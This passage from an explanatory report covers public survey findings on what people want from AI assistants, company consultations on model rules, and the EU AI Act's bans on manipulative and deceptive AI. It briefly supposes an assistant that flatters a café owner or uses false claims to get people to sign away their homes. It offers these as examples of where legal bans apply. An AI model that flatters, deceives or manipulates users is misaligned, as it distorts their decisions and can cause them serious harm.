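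The researchers sorted the answers by the values that people mentioned. The most widely rejected category was "Influential", which 265 people, or 18 percent, opposed. Twelve people supported it, five had mixed views, and the other 1,218 didn't mention it. Some opponents wanted AI to leave decisions to the user. Others objected to political, commercial or cultural bias, which the researchers counted in the same category. Because it includes these complaints about bias, the 18 percent may overstate opposition to influence itself. It may also understate that opposition, since the researchers didn't ask people directly about influence.

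Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached a quarter. This fits Kazeev and Phan's claim that people want accuracy when they think about it, even if they reward agreement in the moment. But respondents meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, while others wanted views that experts or the public might reject. They also disagreed about how human an AI should seem, with 131 in favour of human-like behaviour and 76 against. Many of those with mixed feelings about safety restrictions wanted to be able to override them after a warning.

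No one asked for an AI that would promote inner harmony, self-respect or meaning in life. That doesn't show that people would refuse one, since people write what comes to mind first in a short answer. The categories are also approximate. When a second person coded a tenth of the answers, agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better test of the opt-in proposal would be to describe the coach to people, offer it to them, and count how many keep it switched on after it first disagrees with them.

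Companies have also asked the public about their models' rules. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about 1,000 people helped draft principles that Anthropic used to train an experimental model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the project included only US citizens. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, then decided itself which changes to make. It changed some of its rules where respondents disagreed with them, but rejected other proposals as too risky, including one for customised political content.

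### What the law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI, and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, since February 2025. These are two of the nine prohibited practices listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the Act is narrow. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. An assistant that flattered the café owner into staying open for another month would probably fall outside the ban, while one that used false claims to get people to sign away their homes would much more clearly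 fall within it.

Both bans remained after lawmakers revised the Act in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release describes the changes as simplifying the law while keeping its main provisions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval. The revision added the ninth ban, which applies from December 2026 and covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

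Another EU law may cover some of the ways products hold people's attention. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that a leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act would ban ten manipulative designs, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions. The Act was still a draft as of that report, on 9 November.
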